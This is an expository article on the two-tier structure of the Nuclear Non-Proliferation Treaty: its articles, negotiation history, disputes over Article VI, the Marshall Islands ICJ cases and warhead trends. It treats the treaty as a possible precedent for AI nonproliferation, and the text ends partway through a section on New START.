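# The two-tier structure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for AI nonproliferation

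## What the treaty says and how it divides states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states and keep their arsenals. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. In return, the treaty promises them help with civil nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament.

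People who want to limit the spread of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the NPT as a model. Whether they would also copy its two-tier structure depends on how that structure works, most of which is set out in the treaty's text.

### The duties of each class

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has a preamble and eleven articles. Article I prohibits a nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The state also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II prohibits a non-nuclear-weapon state from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking or accepting help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government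 cannot avoid the ban by saying that a device is for civilian work such as digging canals.

The two articles mirror each other on transfer but not on possession. Article I does not limit the size of the five arsenals or bar the five states from improving them. It does not grant these states a right to nuclear weapons, but it does not require them to give theirs up either. Its ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so two nuclear-weapon states may help each other with warhead design as long as neither transfers a weapon to the other.

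Article III deals with safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its own territory or under its control anywhere. A state joining now must begin negotiating by the day it joins and have the agreement in force within eighteen months.

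The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Each has instead made what the IAEA calls a voluntary offer. IAEA's *Legally bound* explains that the state lists eligible facilities and the agency may choose some of them to inspect. This lets the IAEA monitor large amounts of plutonium in the United Kingdom, for example, and seal a shipment before it leaves a nuclear-weapon state for a non-nuclear one. But the state can also withdraw material from the system, and in its findings for 2024 the IAEA could conclude only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the state's agreement allowed. Inspectors in a non-nuclear-weapon state look for signs of a forbidden bomb programme, whereas a nuclear-weapon state's bomb programme is lawful and is not inspected.

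One part of Article III binds both classes of state. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. The treaty therefore regulates trade as well as possession, and its trade rule applies only when the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Article IV gives the restricted states their main benefit. It preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided they respect Articles I and II. Parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing regions. The article does not specify quantities or create a fund. It also does not resolve the problem that a plant enriching uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for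 a weapon.

Article V went further because its drafters thought nuclear explosions might have civil uses, an idea that now looks odd. It entitles non-nuclear-weapon states to the benefits of such explosions at a charge that excludes the cost of research and development, though these states cannot hold the technology themselves.

In Article VI, the disarmament clause, each party, nuclear-armed or not, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The negotiations are also to aim at "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". How negotiators settled on those words and what the words require have long been disputed. Article VI has no inspectorate or fixed deadlines, whereas the safeguards in Article III come with an inspectorate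 and deadlines in days and months.

### The 1967 cut-off and the membership

The treaty divides states into classes in the last sentence of Article IX(3), after the rules on ratification. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so by then, most recently China in October 1964.

The criterion is a historical event, so a state's later conduct cannot change its classification. Because India first tested in 1974, it can join the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up all its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes that the same condition applies to every state still outside the treaty. A nuclear-weapon state that dismantled its last warhead would still meet the treaty's definition. Legal status and actual possession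 can therefore differ, so the term "nuclear-armed state" is useful for any state that has the weapons, whatever its status under the treaty.

A state could meet the definition of a nuclear-weapon state without joining the treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists France and China as joining only in 1992, so for the treaty's first 22 years two of the five nuclear-weapon states had not accepted even the modest duties of Article I. Several non-nuclear states also joined late, including South Africa (1991), Argentina (1995), Brazil (1998) and Cuba (2002). Ireland signed and ratified on the day the treaty opened for signature.

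The treaty has 191 parties if North Korea is included. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, so some sources count 190.

| Group | Members | Position under the NPT | Safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | Parties; may not pass weapons on | Voluntary offers; the IAEA selects from facilities on the state's own list |
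| Non-nuclear-weapon states | 185 states, not counting North Korea | Parties; may not acquire weapons | Comprehensive agreements in 182; three states had yet to bring one into force |
| Nuclear-armed states that never joined | India, Israel, Pakistan | None | Agreements limited to particular items |
| North Korea | – | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | None in operation |
| South Sudan | – | Has not joined; no nuclear weapons | None |

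The unequal bargain has been remarkably successful at attracting members. Every state that stayed out, except South Sudan, has nuclear weapons.

### Changing the rules, or leaving

Article VIII makes it very hard for the parties to remove this division by amendment. Any party may propose an amendment, but a conference meets to consider it only if a third of the parties request one. Approval then requires a majority of all parties, at present 96 of 191. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sat on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated. A majority that includes all of those states must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

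Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment, either by voting against it or by refusing to ratify it. The non-nuclear members of the Board have the same power, which gives non-nuclear states some protection against an amendment that would make them worse off. But seats on the Board rotate, while the five keep their veto permanently. All five would have to agree to any amendment that changed their own position, such as one that admitted India as a nuclear-weapon state, abolished that category, or set a deadline for disarmament.

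The treaty also provides for review conferences, normally every five years, at which the parties assess how it is working. The conferences cannot rewrite the treaty. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded the parties that their legal obligations remained in place.

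In 1968 the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states had a possible end date, because Article X(2) called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for further fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely. Governments still argue over whether by doing so the parties also agreed that the five nuclear-weapon states could keep their weapons indefinitely. The first draft of the 2026 outcome document included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The UN's account lists that principle among the passages that later drafts removed or weakened.

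Under Article X(1), any party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, including a statement of those events. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the condition is met. Withdrawal is the only remedy that a non-nuclear-weapon state objecting to its place in the treaty can use without anyone else's consent. North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal.

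### The overlap with the Security Council

The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto over its decisions. The NPT does not create this link. The UN Charter, signed in June 1945, named the permanent members before any of the five had tested a weapon. The two groups have matched fully only since 1971, when the government in Beijing took over China's seat from the one in Taipei.

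The overlap matters because serious cases go to the Security Council. The IAEA Board may report a state's non-compliance with its safeguards agreement to the Council (US Department of Energy, *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2021), and states also send it notices of withdrawal. Each of the five can block enforcement measures against itself or a friendly state, which no non-nuclear-weapon state can do. The treaty has no inspector to find that a state has breached its Article VI duty to negotiate, and no procedure for referring such a breach.

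The inequality thus has two parts: permission to keep weapons, and control over the rules and their enforcement. A state could resent either without much minding the other.

### Compliance and legitimacy

Claims that inequality has "weakened" the treaty often do not distinguish between a state joining it, complying with what it has accepted, and agreeing to stricter rules that nobody can force on it.

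Iran shows that a state can belong to the treaty without complying with its safeguards obligations. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA Board, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said a year had passed since the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Inspectors had not seen the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz, or the facilities at Isfahan, in that time, and the agency could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iran's foreign ministry says that military strikes on its nuclear sites disrupted normal cooperation, and that Iran remains a party to the treaty and considers itself bound by it, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Three of the four governments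 that complained are nuclear-weapon states, which have no comparable duty to open all their own nuclear material to inspection.

A state can comply with the NPT without supporting stricter rules. The IAEA's additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Without one, the agency can confirm that the material a state has declared remains in peaceful use, but it does not conclude that nothing is undeclared. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 had a protocol in force. The other 45 were not in breach of the NPT for lacking one. A government that is tired of unequal treatment can refuse the protocol or hold up a review conference while still meeting all its commitments. If inequality does harm, the harm may well appear in such refusals and delays before it appears in any violation.

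Legitimacy also has two meanings. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of governments and peoples that the treaty has a right to bind them. Researchers can measure this at least partly from surveys and diplomatic records. Normative legitimacy is whether the treaty actually has that right, which is a matter for moral and political argument. The two can diverge because states may accept or reject a rule based on whether it suits them, not whether it is fair.

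Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, wrote in Mint in January 2026 that the nuclear-weapon states had reneged on disarmament, in a regime that always treated some as "more equal than others". He predicted that other states would soon reject its constraints and build their own deterrents. He could be right about the broken promise and still be wrong about how other states will respond. Nakamitsu also linked the two at the close of the 2026 conference, when she told the five nuclear-weapon states that they could not assume others would uphold non-proliferation while they neglected Article VI. Both have long experience of the regime, but the claim that neglecting disarmament leads other states to abandon non-proliferation needs evidence from what states have done, beyond diplomats' strong sense of unfairness.

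### The question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing power they supply. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An AI nonproliferation regime would be a set of formal or informal rules to keep certain AI capabilities or their inputs from spreading to more actors. It might limit who can buy chips, train very large models, or obtain weights.

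Restricting AI capabilities in this way could entrench a division like the one in the NPT. The designers of such a regime would not have to copy the treaty's 1967 cutoff date or its amendment rule. They could tie access to conduct, or let latecomers qualify. But like the NPT's drafters, they would be setting limits when some states already had the capability and others did not, and they would need the consent of the states that had it.

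## How the two tiers were negotiated and what Article VI promised

Governments first tried to control nuclear weapons without sorting states into classes. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, adopted unanimously in January 1946, set up an atomic energy commission whose tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals. Only the United States had the bomb then, and in June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the commission.

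Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, groups the Baruch Plan with other proposals of the time that asked nations to surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation. This organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would eventually have had no more right to a bomb than any other country.

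The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps in Baruch's plan. The system would be built in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until international control was working. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union, still three years from its first test, would have to admit inspectors and put its nuclear work under the new authority. Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of violators. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in a UN where American allies and friends held most of the votes. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls. The United States saw this as disarming without a way to verify that others were complying.

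Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe, in the same review, also blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet suspicion was reasonable whatever Baruch intended, because if the scheme had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had the weapons and the knowledge, while the Soviet Union would have had neither.

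Disarmament stayed on the UN's agenda after the plan failed. In 1954, when the Soviet Union and Britain also had nuclear weapons, the Assembly voted unanimously for work on a convention that would ban all nuclear weapons and convert existing stocks to peaceful use, but no such convention was agreed. In December 1961, the Assembly adopted a much narrower Irish proposal, under which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to pass them on or help others build them, and all other states would promise not to receive or build them. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), a study of the negotiations for the think tank Chatham House, treats this resolution as the mandate for the NPT. The two tiers began with the Irish proposal because it did not require the nuclear powers to give up their own weapons.

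### The demand for balance

Serious bargaining began only once the superpowers wanted a treaty. The main obstacle was an American-backed plan for a multilateral nuclear force within NATO, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons. By late 1966 the two governments had privately agreed that the United States would give up the plan and NATO would keep its existing nuclear arrangements.

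The formal negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. Its members were five NATO states, five Warsaw Pact states and eight non-aligned states, including India, Sweden, Mexico and Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic). France had a seat but did not take part, and China had no seat. Therefore, only three of the five states that the treaty would recognize as nuclear-weapon states took part in negotiating it.

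From the early 1960s, some non-aligned governments wanted to tie non-proliferation to disarmament. India and Sweden proposed versions of a package with a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of weapons material, and cuts in the US and Soviet arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union replied that linking the two subjects would endanger both. In September 1965 the eight non-aligned members issued a joint memorandum asking that a treaty be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps towards disarmament. Including "or followed by" was a significant concession, because it allowed the treaty to come first.

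The eight also drafted what became resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965), which the UN General Assembly adopted that November. The Assembly asked for a treaty that would be a step towards disarmament and have an acceptable balance of responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It did not define balance, and governments understood the word differently. India took it to mean that the nuclear powers should stop making weapons. In a committee debate that the United Nations recorded the same year, one delegate was content with much less. He preferred the American draft of the time to the Soviet one, partly because a clause in it would let non-nuclear countries judge how sincere the nuclear powers' efforts were.

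On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts with eight articles, which the 1967 United Nations yearbook chapter *Disarmament and Related Matters* describes. Articles I and II contained the bans on transfer and acquisition almost as they stand today. The superpowers could not agree on inspection, so they left Article III blank. The draft had no disarmament article, but its preamble declared an intention to end the arms race, an idea Canada had proposed as a compromise.

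Four members backed the draft without reservation: Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Most of the others wanted changes.

| Demand | Who pressed it | Draft of August 1967 | Treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disarmament article | Mexico, Romania, Brazil | Statement of intent in the preamble | Article VI, a duty to pursue negotiations |
| Named disarmament steps | India, Romania and, for a time, Sweden | None | None |
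| Access to civil nuclear technology | Mexico, Nigeria | An article on peaceful uses, with further promises in the preamble | Articles IV and V |
| A right to make civil nuclear explosives | Brazil, India | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A limited term | Italy, West Germany | Unlimited duration | 25 years, then a decision on extension |
| Security guarantees | Egypt, Romania, Nigeria, India | None | None |
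| Safeguards on the nuclear powers' civil plants | Sweden | Article left blank | Duty only for non-nuclear-weapon states |

### What the other states won, and what they did not

Mexico supplied the core of Article VI. It wanted the nuclear powers' declarations on disarmament and peaceful uses moved from the preamble into the articles, where they would create duties rather than state aims. In September 1967 its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed that the parties "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of objectives. According to Harries, Castañeda called this duty an "imperfect obligation" and told the committee that insisting on specific disarmament measures would amount to opposing any treaty at all.

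Sweden came to the same view. Its ambassador, Alva Myrdal, was among the most persistent advocates of disarmament in Geneva, but late in the talks she conceded that a treaty could hardly legally require states to reach agreement, and said that naming particular measures would be counterproductive. The superpowers added a disarmament article to their revised draft of January 1968 but left out Mexico's list. Swedish amendments aimed to tighten the wording, and the committee's text was final on 11 March.

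India held out for specific disarmament measures to the end and then refused to sign. The other states had to choose between a vague promise and no treaty. Harries argues that most governments thought the treaty unjust but saw the further spread of nuclear weapons as a far greater threat to their interests. His argument explains why they accepted so little on disarmament, and suggests that they would have been reluctant to wreck the treaty later over the same complaint.

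The demand for civil access met less resistance because the superpowers had already offered some of it, and the treaty devoted two articles to it. But Brazil and India also wanted non-nuclear states to have the right to develop nuclear explosives for engineering work. The treaty did not grant this right because nobody could make such a device without learning how to make a bomb.

American allies were largely responsible for the 25-year term. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, said he owed it to younger Germans not to sign for ever. Italy's ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" and asked for something more flexible. Italy first proposed that the treaty run for a fixed period and then renew only for parties that had not given notice. Any state could then have left at the end of a term without citing extraordinary events. Under the final text, the parties would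 instead decide on extension by majority vote, so a dissatisfied minority could not let its membership lapse.

The five-yearly review conference was another concession. British diplomats told West Germany that it would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones, which would have to account for their record. Britain also proposed that the conferences examine whether the purposes in the preamble, which include disarmament, were being achieved. But a review conference can criticise a nuclear-weapon state and cannot penalise it.

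The negotiations failed most plainly on security guarantees. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them. Egypt, Nigeria and India also asked for guarantees, but the treaty contains none. Instead, in June 1968 the Security Council welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they intended to help any non-nuclear party attacked with nuclear weapons, though each of the three could veto that help. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states said they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, but they reserved the right to do so in certain circumstances.

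This gap hurt some states more than others. West Germany and Japan resented their place in the treaty as much as any non-aligned country did. Franz Josef Strauss, a leading figure on the German right, compared the treaty to Versailles. Walt Rostow, the US national security adviser, admitted to the Soviet ambassador that it was hard to make states appear to accept "third-class nuclear status". But both allies were negotiating with Washington over nuclear protection at the same time. Egypt and Nigeria had no such protector, so they would get less in return for the same legal obligations.

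### A treaty without tiers

Latin American governments had meanwhile written a treaty with the same rules for every member. They opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, six months before the superpowers tabled their joint draft. Its members may not make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) reports that over 20 countries signed at first and that every state in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually ratified it. Governments in the South Pacific, South-East Asia and Africa later agreed similar nuclear-weapon-free zones.

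The comparison shows that states will renounce nuclear weapons without creating a privileged class, but not that the NPT could have done the same. No Latin American state had nuclear weapons in 1967, so treating them all equally did not require any of them to dismantle an arsenal. The NPT's negotiators needed the signatures of governments that already had thousands of warheads and had made clear that they would not sign a treaty obliging them to disarm.

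Even Tlatelolco left some inequality in place. Its members wrote a protocol in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons against them. The nuclear powers signed it with reservations that kept open the use of those weapons in some circumstances, and the members did not object. The same rules apply to every member in the region, but the region's safety still depends partly on outside states that kept their arsenals.

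States can adopt both models because Article VII of the NPT preserves the right of any group of states to conclude a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons from their territories. A Latin American government can belong to both the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, with the same duties as its neighbours under Tlatelolco and different duties from the United States under the NPT.

### Two readings of Article VI

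The negotiators settled on a duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith". Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether a government satisfies Article VI by making an honest attempt to negotiate, or whether the parties must reach agreement.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, addressed Article VI while answering a different question. In 1994 the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the reply. The Court said that using the weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The International Court of Justice (1996) then turned to Article VI because it believed that international law would suffer as long as disagreement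 over the legality of nuclear weapons lasted, and that complete nuclear disarmament was the best way to end it.

The judges read Article VI as more than a duty to behave in a certain way. They called it "an obligation to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. The parties had a twofold obligation "to pursue and to conclude" negotiations. The Court was divided on other questions, but it concluded unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament under strict and effective international control.

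The Court's reasoning was brief. It quoted Article VI, cited General Assembly resolutions going back to 1946, and relied on the general principle that states must perform their obligations in good faith. It did not examine what the negotiators in Geneva had said about the clause.

Christopher Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) is the best-known case against this reading. Ford was then a US State Department official defending his government's record, but his arguments do not depend on that. He first points out that the Court's opinion was advisory, so it does not bind states, and that nobody had asked the Court what Article VI meant. A dissenting judge, Stephen Schwebel, called the passage a dictum, a remark on a matter not before the Court.

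His textual argument is stronger. The drafters wrote firm duties elsewhere in the treaty. Under Articles I and II states "undertake not to" transfer or acquire weapons, and under Article III they must accept safeguards. If the drafters had wanted to oblige states to conclude a disarmament agreement, they could have written "conclude", but they chose "pursue", which allows for failure. Ford also points out that an agreement needs two willing sides. If one government negotiates honestly and another refuses, the Court's reading gives no clear way to decide whether the honest one has broken the treaty.

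The drafting history supports the same reading. States proposed specific disarmament duties, and the superpowers refused them. Even Myrdal, who had every reason to claim as much for Article VI as she could, told the committee that a duty to reach agreement was hardly feasible. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, denied that the article required the United States to achieve any disarmament agreement. International lawyers normally start with a treaty's words in their context and use its drafting history to confirm or clarify them. Here both support Ford on the narrow question of whether Article VI requires a concluded agreement.

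John Burroughs, a lawyer who works for the abolition of nuclear weapons, still defends the Court. Burroughs (2026), in *Remarks of John Burroughs*, accepts that a duty to negotiate normally requires only meaningful talks. He thinks Article VI is an exception because of the treaty's design, in which states stop the spread of the weapons, then end the arms race, then eliminate the arsenals. He also believes that the judges' fear of nuclear war influenced their finding. His defence rests on the treaty's purpose more than its wording. A version of it survives Ford's objection about unwilling partners if the duty to reach a result falls on the parties together. Ford himself allows that one might arguably find them collectively in breach, but that finding would not establish which government was to blame.

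Ford's claims about the order of disarmament are less secure. The preamble refers to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. Ford infers that the nuclear-weapon states need not eliminate their arsenals before the whole world disarms. He also reads the preamble as making an easing of tension between states a condition of disarmament. Burroughs replies that general disarmament is not a legal precondition, and he notes that states banned biological and chemical weapons through separate conventions without waiting for it. The text of Article VI supports Burroughs, since it lists nuclear disarmament and a treaty on general disarmament as separate subjects of negotiation. A government that refused to discuss nuclear disarmament until it had a general treaty would be ignoring part of the article. The question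 is still disputed, and Burroughs reports that Russia came close to asserting such a condition at the 2026 review conference.

Ford also suggests that Article VI could be "more an aspirational provision" than one with which anybody expected strict compliance. That fits poorly with the history he relies on. The August 1967 draft already had aspirational language in its preamble, which Mexico and others rejected as too weak. They obtained an article in its place, so the change must have added some duty.

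On Ford's main reading, that duty requires a real, good-faith effort to bring about negotiations, and a state that makes no such effort is in breach. He admits that this test is hard to apply because it depends on a government's intentions, and no government would confess to bad faith. He counts formal talks, unilateral cuts and steps to reduce international tension as evidence of compliance. In a debate with Ford at the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the law professor Daniel Joyner argued that the arms control talks held so far were not disarmament negotiations, and that the nuclear-weapon states were therefore in breach. Ford and Joyner disagreed about what Article VI covers as well as about the record. Ford would count a treaty that caps or trims two arsenals as evidence of compliance, but Joyner might not.

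Joyner also holds that the NPT is a contract of exchange with three equal purposes: non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament. A critical review of his book for the Arms Control Association agrees that the nuclear powers' original drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and that the commitments on peaceful use and disarmament were added once non-nuclear states joined the talks. But it does not follow that a breach of one promise releases states from another. The parties considered making non-proliferation conditional on specific disarmament measures and decided against it.

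Review conferences could in principle have settled the argument, because under the law of treaties a later agreement among the parties can guide interpretation. In 2000 the conference agreed on thirteen "practical steps" to implement Article VI, and some governments and campaigners have since used them as the test of compliance. Ford answers that the parties agreed to the steps as good policy, not as an interpretation of the treaty. He is probably right about their legal force. But a government that endorses the steps and then drops them gives others some reason to doubt its good faith, and good faith is what matters even on Ford's reading.

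The non-nuclear states thought they had been promised more than the legal argument covers. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee that without some progress on disarmament the treaty "will not last". William Foster, the chief American negotiator, said that all agreed the treaty should be a step towards further nuclear disarmament. These statements did not create a duty to disarm by any date, but the nuclear powers used them to encourage an expectation of progress and so win signatures. A government can be right that the nuclear powers failed to meet that expectation even if a court would find no violation.

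### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons repeatedly between 1946 and 1958 while administering the islands for the UN, tried to have the question settled in court. On 24 April 2014, by then independent and a party to the NPT, it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing in their duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. Because India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal, the claims against those four had to rest on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. Burroughs believes the 1996 opinion implies that this duty exists in customary law, though the Court did not expressly say so.

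The International Court of Justice can hear a case only against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands filed applications against nine states, of which only Britain, India and Pakistan had made general declarations accepting jurisdiction, according to the Court's judgment in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016). The Marshall Islands invited the other six, including four of the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept jurisdiction for this case. None did, so the cases against them did not proceed.

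The Marshall Islands alleged that Britain had breached both parts of the obligation the Court had stated in 1996, by neither pursuing disarmament negotiations in good faith nor bringing them to a conclusion. It said Britain had opposed the efforts of most other states to begin such negotiations, and complained that Britain was improving its nuclear forces and planned to keep them indefinitely. It asked the judges to order Britain to take all steps necessary to comply within a year, including starting negotiations itself if necessary.

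Britain raised five objections to the case going ahead. The Court considered only the first, that the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its application. Britain had also objected that the other nuclear-armed states had essential interests at stake but were absent, and that a ruling would have no practical effect.

The International Court of Justice reasoned that a dispute could exist only if Britain had been aware, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged all nuclear-weapon states to do more. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegate had said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The court found that the foreign minister had made an appeal and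 accused nobody of a breach. The delegate had alleged a breach, but had criticised all the nuclear powers at once without identifying anything Britain had done, and Britain had not attended the conference.

The Marshall Islands also argued that the Nayarit statement was publicly available online and that the two countries had voted on opposite sides of UN disarmament resolutions. The judges answered that such resolutions contain many separate propositions, so a vote does not reveal a state's position on each. They added that the lawsuit itself could not create a dispute that had not existed before.

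On 5 October 2016 the judges split eight to eight on Britain's objection that there was no dispute, and the president's casting vote upheld it. They decided by nine votes to seven that they could not proceed to the merits. The cases against India and Pakistan failed for the same reason, each by nine votes to seven, according to the law firm Fietta's note *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

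The legal scholar Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez accused the Court of bowing to the nuclear-weapon states. In *The International Law Gaze*, he called the outcome a fiasco and grouped it with the Court's 1974 decision ending New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. Half the judges also thought the objection should fail. The Court did not rule on whether Britain had complied with Article VI, and it neither withdrew its 1996 reading of the article nor applied it to any state's conduct.

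## The disarmament record since 1970

Even without a court ruling on Article VI, one can compare the nuclear-weapon states' record with the expectation they encouraged in 1968 that the treaty would be a step towards nuclear disarmament.

### Warhead numbers

When the NPT entered into force in 1970, the world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The arms race that Article VI was meant to end "at an early date" continued for another sixteen years. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. Around 55,000 remained when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. By the start of 2026 the total was about 12,187, which is 83% below the peak and about two-thirds below the 1970 level. These are estimates, since most governments keep their figures secret.

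The total includes usable warheads, which are held in military stockpiles on missiles, at bomber bases or in storage, and retired warheads, which are still largely intact and awaiting dismantlement. *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the two separately. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the number of retired warheads fell by 185 and the number of usable ones rose by 131, so the total fell by 54. The world's arsenal is still shrinking only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

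| State | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Retired warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | 600 | 620 | – |
| France | 290 | 290 | 80 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | – |
| India | 180 | 190 | – |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | – |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | – |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | – |
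| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,442 |

The one-year rise is weak evidence of a build-up. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 extra warheads, and SIPRI adjusts its estimates every year. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes the Russian and American stockpiles as relatively stable in 2025. The longer trend is more convincing, since Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth consecutive year in which usable warheads increased.

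All nine nuclear-armed states are also modernising their forces. They can do this without adding warheads, by replacing old missiles, submarines and aircraft with better ones. But new weapons last for decades, so buying them shows that a government expects to keep a nuclear force. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that an Italian member of parliament told a campaigners' forum that some of the systems now being built would serve until 2085 or later. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) puts spending on nuclear arsenals at $118.8 billion in 2025, 19% more than the year before.

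Three of the five nuclear-weapon states are enlarging their arsenals or have announced plans to. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields by January 2026. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026 and said France would stop publishing the arsenal's size.

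### The end of New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic (long-range) forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). It did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, or require either side to dismantle any warheads.

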